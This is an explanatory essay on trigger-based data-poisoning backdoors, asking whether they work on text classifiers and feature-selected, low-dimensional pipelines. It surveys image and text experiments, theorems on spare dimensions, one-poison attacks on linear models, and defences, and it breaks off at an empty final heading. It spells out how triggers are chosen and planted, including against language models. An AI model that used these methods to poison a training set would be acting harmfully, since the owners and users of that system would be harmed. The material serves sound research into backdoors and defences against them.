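# Does trigger-based data poisoning work on text and other low-dimensional or feature-selected pipelines?

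## The question and the concepts it needs

Trigger-based data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which an attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in part of the training data. The trigger can be a patch of pixels in a photograph, a rare word in an email or an odd combination of values in a row of a table. A model trained on the altered data behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger appears. Researchers call this learned rule a backdoor.

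NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that most backdoor attacks target computer vision. Attacks on audio, text and malware detectors also exist, but text is harder to work with because it consists of discrete words, and a clumsy insertion can spoil the meaning. Image models also receive each photograph as many thousands of numbers, whereas many simpler systems discard most of their input before training starts.

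Suppose a patch in the corner of a photo reliably fools a photo classifier. A trigger word may not work as well on a spam filter that counts words and keeps only the 500 most useful ones. If the word is not among the 500, the filter discards it. If it is, it probably already helps to sort ordinary mail, and it is unclear whether the filter can also learn to treat it as a trigger.

An attacker can poison such a filter in at least some ways. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) note in *BadNets* that attacks on machine learning began with spam filters. One early attack that NIST describes used spam filled with words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block good messages. That attack damages the whole filter and its owner would soon notice, whereas a filter with a backdoor has to handle ordinary mail as it did before.

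### How the attack works

*A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) divides the preparation for a backdoor attack into three steps. Using the backdoor is the fourth step.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger. It should be rare in ordinary data, so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and hard for a person to notice.
2. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and usually changes their labels to the target class, meaning the answer that the backdoor should produce.
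3. The victim trains a model on the mixture of clean and altered examples.
4. The attacker adds the trigger to a new input and submits it to the finished model.

In data poisoning, strictly defined, the attacker controls only the data. Some backdoor attacks also change the training code or the model's weights, so their success is weaker evidence about what altered data can do alone.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines the attack formally. The attacker starts with a clean training set $S$ and a budget $\alpha$, the fraction of $S$ they can alter. They pick a subset $S_P$ with $|S_P| \le \alpha |S|$ and apply a trigger function $\tau$ to each example in it, which inserts the pattern and may change the label. Training on the altered set must make the model vulnerable to the trigger while keeping its performance on clean inputs about the same.

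The usual measurements follow these two conditions. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to that class. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. A success rate means little without a baseline. If an unpoisoned spam filter already lets 8% of spam through, an attack success rate of 8% is no evidence that the attack worked. Definitions also vary, so figures from different papers are not always directly comparable. Sheng and colleagues note that some researchers use the name "label flip rate" when they count only inputs from outside the target class.

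The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training set that the attacker altered or added. It varies widely. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, poisoned 20% of the training examples in their text datasets. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* describes a patch trigger that worked on an image-and-text model with 300 poisoned images out of 3 million, or 0.01%. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than the rate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one backdoor attack on language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As few as 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model, and the number needed did not grow with the size of the model or its dataset.

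Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the altered examples are labelled correctly. In *dirty-label* poisoning they have wrong labels, such as spam that contains the trigger word but is marked "not spam". In *clean-label* poisoning every label is correct. The attacker might add the trigger word only to legitimate mail, so that the classifier comes to associate the word with legitimate mail. NIST considers the clean-label setting more realistic, since attackers often supply data that someone else labels. For instance, people can submit files to a malware database, but antivirus software determines which files are labelled malicious. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, however.

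### The image experiments of 2017

Two experiments from 2017 became the template for most later work. Gu and colleagues first used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner was always dark in the clean images. They put the trigger on copies of random training images, gave the copies false labels, added them to the training set, and retrained a convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier at the time.

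The experimenters tested the one-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of marked digits. A harder version relabelled every marked digit as the next one up, so the network had to recognise the digit and then shift its answer. This worked on more than 99% of marked images. The average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned data. The attack still succeeded when marked images made up only 10% of the training data. The experimenters also found filters inside the network that responded specifically to the trigger.

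The next experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a sticky note. The poisoned detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the unpoisoned detector and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones. The experimenters also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a poisoned detector labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

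The attacker in *BadNets*, which is often cited as the first data-poisoning backdoor, can do more than poison data. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a model. The company can change anything about the training, and in some of the digit attacks the experimenters had to adjust the training settings to get the network to fit the poisoned data.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, took that power away. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add examples. The victim was a face recognition network trained on a set of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the blended attack, the experimenters mixed a faint pattern $k$ into the whole of each face image $x$:

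$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the pattern, unrelated to the budget above. It can be low in the training images, which a person might inspect, and higher when the attacker uses the backdoor. With a random noise pattern at $\alpha = 0.2$ in training and $0.5$ in use, 115 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 97.43%. Clean accuracy was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. With the same number of images, a cartoon cat pattern reached 83.00% at $\alpha = 0.02$ in training, which is almost invisible, and $0.2$ in use.

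Those 115 images are about 0.02% of the dataset, but all of them were labeled as one person. The average person in the dataset has roughly 470 images, so about a fifth of the examples in the target class were poisoned.

The attack could also fail. When the noise pattern was trained at 0.2 but used at only 0.1, the same 115 images succeeded 1.83% of the time. Chen and colleagues also tried blending pictures of glasses onto the faces at low strength. With purple sunglasses, the attack needed 57 poisoned images to pass 90% success, but the same number reached only 7.25% with large black-framed glasses. They suspected that the sunglasses worked better because they changed a larger area of the face. So even on images, which have thousands of input values, a trigger has to be strong enough for the model to learn.

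### Two meanings of "watermark"

The literature uses "watermark" for two different things. In attack papers it mostly means the trigger, or one style of trigger. Chen and colleagues describe the visible cartoon as a watermark on the face, and *EX-RAY* (2021) separates "patch" backdoors, whose trigger sits in one place, from "watermark" backdoors, whose trigger spreads over the whole image. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), watermarking instead means laying a faint copy of one target image over the poison images. The attacker wants the model to misclassify that one target and adds nothing to it at test time, so there is no trigger in the usual sense.

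In papers on dataset ownership, a watermark is a pattern that the owner plants in a dataset to find out later who has used it. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023) uses a clean-label backdoor for this purpose. If a stranger's model reacts to the secret pattern, it probably learned from the protected data. The owner may need a much weaker effect than an attacker, who needs a reliable reaction, because a detectable one can be enough. It is clearer to call the attacker's pattern a "trigger" and the owner's a "watermark".

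### Three things that "dimension" can mean

Arguments about whether poisoning needs "high-dimensional" data often run together three quantities.

The *ambient dimension* is the number of input features the model receives. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 features, and a colour photo at the size commonly used for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528.

The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which clean data actually varies. Most settings of 150,528 numbers look like static, and real photographs occupy a tiny, structured part of the space. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how large that part is. Their method rests on the fact that in $m$ dimensions the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ of a point grows like $r^m$. The distances to a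 point's nearest neighbours therefore give an estimate of $m$. Write $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_k$ for the distances from a point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, closest first. The estimate of $m$ at that point comes from

$$\frac{1}{m} \approx \frac{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1}$$

Averaging $1/m$ over all points and inverting the result gives an estimate for the whole dataset. Depending on the number of neighbours $k$, the estimates range from 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photos in ten classes) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. In a check on artificial images from a generator with only ten free settings, the estimates were around ten.

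There is less evidence for text. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of text embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent texts. Language models wrote many variations on biomedical texts, and the embeddings of these variations had 768 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of roughly 4 to 32. These estimates measure the spread of rewrites around a single text, so a whole collection of documents may well vary in more directions. We can also infer little from them about word counts.

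The third quantity is the *number of features left after reduction*, such as the 500 words in the spam filter. Reduction lowers the ambient dimension of the classifier's input but can still leave spare dimensions. If the mail varies in only forty directions, most of the 500 dimensions are spare.

The estimates of Pope and colleagues allow for curved shapes, which can span more linear dimensions than their intrinsic dimension. A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one but needs two axes to draw. For a linear model, the unused directions are those outside the smallest flat subspace that contains the clean data. That subspace can have many more than 43 dimensions, so an intrinsic dimension of 43 does not mean that a linear model has 150,485 unused directions.

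### From raw text to a classifier

A simple text classifier usually works in stages, and a trigger word can disappear at several of them. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Stage | Output | What can happen to a trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and clean-up | A list of words | Spelling correction or a filter for odd strings removes it |
| Counting | 20,000 counts, one per vocabulary word | It drops out if the vocabulary excludes very rare words |
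| Selection | 500 of those counts | It stays whole or vanishes |
| Projection, in place of selection | 100 weighted mixtures of all the counts | It may survive in part, mixed with other words |
| Classifier | "Spam" or "not spam" | It matters only if the model gives it enough weight |

The counts, without word order, form a *bag of words*. *Feature selection* keeps some of the counts and discards the rest. *Projection* replaces the counts with a smaller number of combinations of them. For example, principal component analysis uses the directions in which the data varies most.

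If the last stage is linear, the filter computes a score

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the count of word $i$ and $w_i$ is its learned weight. A trigger word $j$ that appears $c$ times shifts the score by $c\,w_j$. If the selection step has dropped word $j$, the shift is exactly zero, however many poisoned emails the attacker sent. Those emails still do something in training. In a dirty-label attack they become ordinary spam with the wrong label, so the attacker has damaged the filter slightly and gained no backdoor. Much depends, then, on who draws up the list of 500 words and from which emails. A list fixed in advance from trusted mail is a different obstacle from one that the filter's owner computes from the poisoned data.

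Many text models have no such bottleneck. Sheng and colleagues name recurrent networks and pre-trained language models as the main targets of text backdoors. These models take the whole text as input, so a trigger word normally reaches them.

### Spare dimensions or planted correlations

Two views of why backdoors work lead to different expectations for the 500-word filter. One view is that a trigger needs directions in the input space that clean data doesn't use. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the mathematics for this view. Suppose a linear classifier receives $d$ numbers, and the clean data lies in a subspace of only $s$ dimensions, with $s < d$. The attacker picks a trigger at right angles to that subspace. No clean example constrains the classifier's weight in that direction, so training can set it to fit the poisoned examples without changing any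 answer on clean data. The dark corner of the MNIST digits is a simple example, because the clean task never uses a pixel that is always dark.

Manoj and Blum generalise the idea to *memorization capacity*, the number of extra regions outside the clean data that a model class can label in any way while staying correct on clean data. They also prove that in some natural settings no attack can meet their criteria for success. If this is right, images are unusually vulnerable, and a text filter reduced to the words it needs could be nearly immune. Manoj and Blum don't draw that conclusion about text, and their opening example is a spam filter with a special character as the trigger, but it has no word-selection step.

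In the rival view, from Khaddaj and colleagues, a trigger is a feature of the data like "has cat ears", and the model learns it the way it learns any other correlation. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. A successful trigger is a strong feature by this definition. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, leaving every label correct, and found that adding a hat to other images then pushed the model towards "cat". Unmodified datasets contain such patterns too. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball".

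Other work has also found natural backdoors in clean models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives examples of natural counterparts to several types of planted backdoor. *EX-RAY* reports that in one round of a competition for backdoor detectors, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

He and colleagues carry the argument over to text. If an attacker puts the meaningless word "mb" into positive film reviews and labels them negative, "mb" becomes an excellent predictor of "negative". They measure the effect by comparing $\hat p$, the share of examples containing a word that have a given label, with $p$, the share one would expect if the word were irrelevant:

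$$z = \frac{\hat p - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that contain the word. If half of all reviews are negative, a word that appears in 100 reviews, all of them negative, scores $z = 0.5/0.05 = 10$. Few honest words are so one-sided, and in their experiments the inserted trigger words stood out as extreme outliers. Nothing in this arithmetic requires thousands of dimensions. A model that counts words seems about as well placed to learn the association as a large neural network.

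Neither body of evidence settles whether the attack works on the small filter. The hat and tennis ball examples come from image models with plenty of room, and the main text experiments of He and colleagues used BERT, a pre-trained language model that reads the full text. The theorem about unused directions shows that spare room is enough for an attack on a linear model, but not that an attack without it must fail, particularly if the attacker accepts a few errors on clean data.

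The two views differ most over a trigger word that the filter keeps and already uses. Suppose the word is "invoice", which appears in both honest mail and spam. The attacker submits spam containing "invoice" labelled "not spam", and this planted correlation pushes the word's weight towards "not spam". Correctly labelled spam that mentions invoices pushes it back. If the poisoned examples outweigh the correctly labelled ones, ordinary invoice spam also gets through, and clean accuracy falls. An attacker might avoid this by using several kept words that never occur together in clean mail, but only if the classifier can respond to the combination without changing its response to each word alone. Anyone who thinks spare room is essential should expect this loss of accuracy whenever a filter has been cut down to what it needs. If planted correlations are enough, a trigger that survives selection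 should still work at a modest poisoning rate, with a loss of clean accuracy too small for the owner to notice.

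## Linear classifiers with and without unused dimensions

Manoj and Blum prove that attacks on a linear classifier succeed when clean data leaves some dimensions unused, and that no attack can succeed when clean data fills the space. Both results use a strict definition of success, and an attacker might accept a weaker result.

### What counts as success

The classifier outputs +1 or −1 and comes from a fixed family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers. One member, $h^*$, labels every clean example correctly, and each class makes up at least 2% of the data. The learner uses *empirical risk minimisation*, which means picking a member of the family that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

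The attacker has a set of allowed *patches*, functions that add a trigger to an input. A patch must not change the true label, so spam with a trigger word is still spam. The attacker knows $h^*$ and the distribution of clean data, and chooses a target label $t$, a patch and a number $m$. They draw $m$ random examples of the opposite class, patch them, label them $t$ and add them to the training set. This is plain dirty-label poisoning, with no effort to find especially damaging examples. The attack succeeds if both of these hold:

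- Some classifier in the family makes no errors at all on the clean and poisoned examples together.
- With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained classifier answers $t$ on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of new patched examples from the opposite class, however many clean examples the learner has.

A classifier with no training errors will also do well on new clean data if the clean training set is large enough, so its owner has no reason to suspect poisoning.

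### An example with three words

Suppose a classifier of film reviews counts only the words "good", "bad" and "cobalt". Clean reviews contain up to three copies each of "good" and "bad", never in equal numbers, and they never contain "cobalt". The classifier calls a review positive if this score is above zero:

$$\text{score} = x_{\text{good}} - x_{\text{bad}} + w\,x_{\text{cobalt}}$$

The weight $w$ on "cobalt" makes no difference to clean reviews. The attacker adds "cobalt" once to some negative reviews and labels them positive. The most negative review possible has three copies of "bad" and scores −3, so adding "cobalt" flips every negative review if $w$ is above 3. Manoj and Blum's proof uses a weight of twice the largest absolute clean score, divided by the size of the trigger, which here is $2 \times 3 / 1 = 6$.

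| Review | Score with $w = 0$ | Score with $w = 6$ | Score without the "cobalt" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" twice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "bad" three times | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| "bad" three times, "cobalt" once | −3 | 3 | −3 |

If the attacker writes "cobalt" ten times, a weight just above 0.3 will do.

Deleting the "cobalt" feature disables this trigger, as dropping a word does in the spam filter. If the owner deletes it before training, some reviews in the training set will have identical counts but opposite labels, so no classifier can fit them all.

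### From one word to many dimensions

The same argument works for any clean data that lies in an $s$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, if we replace "cobalt" with a trigger orthogonal to the subspace.

This shows that a backdoored classifier with no training errors exists, but the learner might pick a different one. A standard result in learning theory closes the gap. Any classifier that fits enough random patched examples will also get most new patched examples "right", in the attacker's sense. The number needed is of the order of

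$$m \approx \frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with $d$ inputs and a constant term, it is $d+1$.

The number of poisoned examples given by the formula does not depend on the size of the clean training set, so their share of the total approaches zero as the clean set grows. The attack on language models that AISI describes showed a similar pattern, but the formula gives a far larger number of poisoned examples. For a filter with 500 words, 95% attack success and $\delta = 0.01$, it gives about 10,000 poisoned emails, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. The resulting number is sufficient in theory, but far fewer emails may be enough in practice.

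The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused. A random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions has a component of length about $\sqrt{s/d}$ inside the clean subspace. This component must be no longer than the *margin* $\gamma$, the distance from the true boundary to the nearest clean example, so that it doesn't change the true label of any clean example. Solving $\sqrt{s/d} \le \gamma$ gives $d \ge s/\gamma^2$.

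Manoj and Blum's theorem requires a little more, with $d$ at least of order $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) lowers this to $(s + \log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$. With $s = 40$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and ignoring constants, the original bound is about 33,000 dimensions and the newer one about 4,500. A vocabulary of 20,000 words would meet only the newer bound, and a filter with 500 words would fall well short of both.

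Random directions are not much use against text, though, because about half the entries of a random vector are negative and word counts in an email cannot be negative. An attacker has a much simpler trigger if they can find a single word that nobody uses but the classifier still counts.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum extend the argument beyond linear classifiers with memorization capacity. Formally, this is the largest $k$ for which there are non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the family contains a classifier $\hat h$ such that

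$$\hat h(x) = b_i \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)] = 1$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean data. The capacity is never negative and never exceeds the VC dimension. For linear classifiers on data in an $s$-dimensional subspace it is at least $d - s$, because each spare direction can carry a trigger of its own. With a capacity of $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once.

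To decide whether an attack is possible, we count only sets that the allowed patches can produce from examples of the opposite class. If the capacity is at least one, some classifier in the family gives the attacker's answer on every point in such a set and agrees with $h^*$ on clean data. That classifier has no training errors, and the formula for $m$ above again gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples.

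A non-zero capacity is also necessary for an attack to meet the definition. The proof starts from a successful attack and the region that contains all its patched examples. The backdoored classifier is wrong almost everywhere in this region, because patches don't change true labels. If clean data also falls there with some probability $p > 0$, the classifier gets nearly all of that data wrong, and its clean error can't become arbitrarily small. So $p$ must be zero. Then $h^*$ and the backdoored classifier agree on clean data but give the region opposite labels, so the capacity is at least one.

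An attacker could fail it and still do well. If the region holds 0.5% of clean data, a backdoor there lowers clean accuracy by about half a percentage point, which the owner of a spam filter might never notice.

### Many dimensions without room, and one dimension with room

In one of the paper's examples, clean data fills a *convex body*, a solid shape without dents or holes, such as a ball or a cube, so that every small ball inside the body contains some clean data. Two linear classifiers with different boundaries disagree on the wedge between them, and part of that wedge lies inside the body. So any classifier that differs from $h^*$ makes mistakes on clean data, and the capacity is zero. This argument holds in any number of dimensions. If clean photographs filled all 150,528 dimensions of their pixel space, a linear image classifier would be just as safe by this definition as a classifier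 with two inputs.

In another example, the input is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the classifier may switch between +1 and −1 at most $d$ times along the interval (here $d$ counts switches, not dimensions). If the true rule needs $s$ switches, the capacity is at least $\lfloor (d-s)/2 \rfloor$, because the classifier can switch just before a chosen point and back just after it, using two switches per point. With ten switches available and two in use, an attacker can change the classifier's output at four points. A single point has zero probability under clean data, so clean accuracy stays perfect.

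This trigger is rather artificial. The input is a single number, so the attacker has to replace all of it with the chosen value and cannot add a trigger to existing content. Still, the example shows that having few dimensions does not always protect a model. A flexible model such as a deep decision tree can single out narrow ranges of one feature, which a linear model cannot do.

### Do the theorems describe real text?

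Word counts are whole numbers, and most are zero, so they look nothing like a convex body. The counts from 5,000 emails span at most 5,000 dimensions, so if the vocabulary has 20,000 words, at least 15,000 directions are unused in the training set. Some of those directions will matter for later mail, but the training data doesn't determine the weights along them.

Cutting the vocabulary to 500 words may remove every unused direction. Even then, gaps between the whole numbers can leave room for a trigger. Take the review classifier again, with "cobalt" deleted, so that clean reviews use both remaining dimensions. The attacker adds 28 copies of "good" and 28 copies of "bad" to a negative review. This doesn't change the true label, which depends on whichever word is more common. Now consider a slightly different classifier:

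$$\text{score} = x_{\text{good}} - 0.9\,x_{\text{bad}}$$

The classifier labels every clean review correctly. For example, a review with two copies of "good" and three of "bad" scores −0.7. But the trigger adds $28 - 0.9 \times 28 = 2.8$ to the score, and the most negative clean review scores −2.7, so the classifier labels every triggered review positive. The attack therefore meets all the conditions above with no unused dimensions.

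The attack works because no clean review lies close to the boundary, so the learner can tilt the boundary slightly without reaching one. Far from the clean data, even a slight tilt moves the boundary a long way. The trigger must be long and conspicuous to move a review that far. The attack also depends on word counts, because a classifier that records only whether each word occurs could not distinguish a triggered review from an ordinary one that contains both words.

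Real labels also break the assumptions. People disagree about whether a lukewarm review is positive, and some users mark newsletters as spam while others don't. Often no classifier in the family fits all the clean labels, so the zero-error condition fails even without poisoning. In that case, the theorems neither guarantee an attack nor rule one out.

With noisy data, the learner has to accept some errors to avoid others, and the attacker may benefit. For example, a filter might train on 10,000 clean emails and 100 poisoned ones, and changing some weights might fit 90 of the poisoned emails but misclassify 40 more clean ones. This would reduce total errors by 50, so a learner that minimises training error would make that change. The attacker would get a success rate of roughly 90%, and the owner would lose 0.4 percentage points of clean accuracy. Whether a change that adds so few clean errors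 exists depends on how often the trigger's words appear in clean emails.

### One poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, drop the zero-error assumption and prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. Their learner fits a weight vector $f$ by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f\|^2 + C\sum_{(x,y)} \max(0,\, 1 - y f^{T}x)$$

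The sum penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the first term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. A smaller $C$ means stronger regularisation.

Suppose the attacker adds one example of length $r$ in an unused direction, with the label +1. No clean example depends on the weight $a$ in that direction, so the learner chooses $a$ to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + C\max(0, 1 - ar)$. While the example scores below 1, the best choice is $a = Cr$, which gives a score of $Cr^2$. Once $r$ is at least $1/\sqrt{C}$, the score reaches 1 and the learner has fully fitted the poisoned example. The attacker can then get any input classified as +1 by adding a large enough multiple of that example. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the best poisoned classifier gives exactly the same answers on clean data as the best unpoisoned one.

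In a direction that clean data does use, the clean examples can push back. The attacker has to allow for the worst case, and the guarantee becomes

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $R$ is the length of the longest clean example, and $\tau$ bounds how closely any clean example lines up with the trigger (0 means a right angle, 1 means the same direction). With $n = 2{,}000$, $R = 1$, $C = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the poisoned example must be about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one. With an unused direction, a length just above 1 is enough. By this measure spare room makes the attack vastly cheaper, but an attacker without it still has a way in. Directions in which clean data varies only slightly fall somewhere in between.

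In practice, the lack of an unused direction can matter much less. Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on Spambase, a dataset that describes each email by 57 numbers, mostly word frequencies. They trained on about 2,000 emails and drew the trigger direction at random. One poisoned example made a linear classifier give the attacker's answer on every triggered test email. As vectors, neither the poisoned example nor the trigger was longer than the longest clean example. Across all their datasets, clean accuracy fell modestly at most.

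Of these results, this one is closest to the small spam filter, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The experimenters changed the 57 numbers directly, whereas a real attacker has to write an email that produces the right numbers. A random direction also requires negative word frequencies. Unlike Manoj and Blum, the experimenters don't require the trigger to preserve the true label, and a change as large as a whole email might well alter it. They leave open whether a filter for outliers would catch the poisoned example.

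### What a defender can do

A learner who knows how wide the margin $\gamma$ should be, perhaps from older trusted data, can test for tampering by searching for a weight vector of length at most $1/\gamma$ that scores every training example at least 1 on the correct side. Manoj and Blum prove that no such vector exists when the trigger has length at most $\gamma$ and the training set contains enough clean and poisoned examples, so failing to find one is a warning of tampering.

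In the review example, clean data requires a weight of at least 1 for "good" and at most −1 for "bad". The shortest such vector has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the attacker adds "cobalt" once to a review with three copies of "bad", "cobalt" needs a weight of 4, and the length rises to 4.24, which would be noticeable. With 20 copies, "cobalt" needs a weight of only 0.2, and the length rises to just 1.43. Detecting this longer trigger would require knowing the clean margin almost exactly.

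The learner can also use *adversarial training*, which minimises the error under the worst allowed patch for each example rather than the ordinary training error. Manoj and Blum prove that, given enough data and the ability to carry out this minimisation, the learner either obtains a classifier that resists backdoors or finds an error high enough to warrant rejecting the dataset.

They tried this on MNIST digits with a small convolutional network and a faint "X" in the top left corner as the trigger. The learner trained against any change of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. These are the results with the digit 0 as the target:

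| Poisoning rate | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean test error, adversarial training | Worst-case training error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 3% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 6% | 41% |

With ordinary training, the clean test error stayed at 1% to 2%, so it could not be used to detect the attack. With adversarial training, the backdoor almost disappeared, and the rising error in the last column showed that something was wrong with the data. Results were similar for the other nine target digits.

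Manoj and Blum also show that learning a classifier that resists backdoors requires about as much data as finding and removing enough of the poisoned examples, so a defender can work on whichever problem is easier. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule that sets off the backdoor, given as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used.

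Adversarial training depends on knowing which changes leave the true label the same. For images, it is a reasonable guess that small changes to each pixel do. Text has no rule this simple, since adding "cobalt" to a review is harmless but adding "not" can reverse its meaning. An owner who could list all the harmless words could delete them from the vocabulary, which would stop the "cobalt" trigger but not the trigger made from 28 copies each of "good" and "bad".

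## Trigger directions and what projection discards

Real data may leave few directions unused, but it usually varies only slightly in many of them. Several statistical papers compare triggers in different directions and find that a trigger of a given length works best where clean data varies least. Principal component analysis (PCA) discards these low-variance directions, so it removes the attacker's best options unless the poisoned examples change which directions it keeps.

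### Distance in standard deviations

*Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that new training examples barely change a model's predictions on the original examples if they lie far from them. This "adaptability hypothesis" is based on kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing an input with the training examples, and the paper's experiments on image networks supported it. The hypothesis implies that an attacker should choose a trigger that moves the poisoned examples far from the clean data.

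How far is far enough? Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, answer with bounds on the model's error. Their attacker picks each training example with probability $\rho$, adds a fixed vector to it and labels it 0, whatever its true class. If we measure error as the absolute difference between the predicted and the true probability of class 1, the bounds are

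$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{r + q}{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{triggered error} \le \frac{r + q}{\rho}$$

The term $r$ is the model's error on new data from the same poisoned mixture it trained on. This error usually shrinks as the dataset grows. The other term, $q$, depends only on the trigger and the clean data. It is the probability that a clean example lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. If this probability differs between the two classes, $q$ is the larger value. The bounds require a trigger that is roughly perpendicular to the line between the class averages, or long compared with the distance between them.

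For example, with normally distributed data and a trigger of length 2, $q$ is 62% when the standard deviation along the trigger is 1, which makes the bounds useless. $q$ falls to 4.6% at a standard deviation of 0.25 and to below one in a million at 0.1. The poisoning rate also matters, because at 1% the bound on triggered error is a hundred times $r + q$.

For normally distributed data, Wang and colleagues prove that the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of least variance. They call an attack successful only if the errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink as fast as an unpoisoned model's error would. Because this standard gets stricter as the number of training examples $n$ grows, the trigger's length must grow like $\sqrt{\ln n}$. Going from a thousand examples to a million multiplies the required length by only about 1.4, and an attacker who is content with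 a fixed success rate doesn't need to lengthen the trigger as $n$ grows.

If clean data doesn't vary in some direction, $q$ is zero for a trigger of any length, so an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed. This matches the results on unused dimensions, but it assumes that the learner learns from poisoned data about as well as from clean data. That assumption is reasonable for flexible methods such as nearest neighbours, but a linear model may be unable to fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, which is the problem memorization capacity describes. Regularisation also sets a minimum trigger length in practice, as the proof for a single poisoned example showed.

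Wang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated two-dimensional data, using a kernel method, 100 training examples and a 20% poisoning rate. The class averages were 6 apart along the first axis, and the variance was 3 along that axis and 0.5 along the second. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs, and triggered error was lowest for triggers along the second axis. But that axis both has the least variance and is perpendicular to the class difference, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two properties.

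They also trained a ResNet image classifier with a small square patch as the trigger, at a poisoning rate of 5%. On MNIST, increasing the patch's pixel value from 1 to 30 (on a 0–255 scale) raised the share of triggered images given the attacker's label from 72% to 99%. Clean accuracy rose from 82% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, the share given the attacker's label rose from 51% to 99%, but this is a weaker test of trigger size because the patch replaces the original pixels, so even a nearly black patch changes a bright photo a great deal.

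The 2024 version of the paper adds a test on text. Wang and colleagues inserted the word "Brunson" into sentences for a translation model, and the attacker's chosen word appeared in more than 96% of the translations. They say this supports the result on directions without variance, but they don't report how much clean sentences vary in the trigger word's direction.

### Why a stronger trigger can backfire

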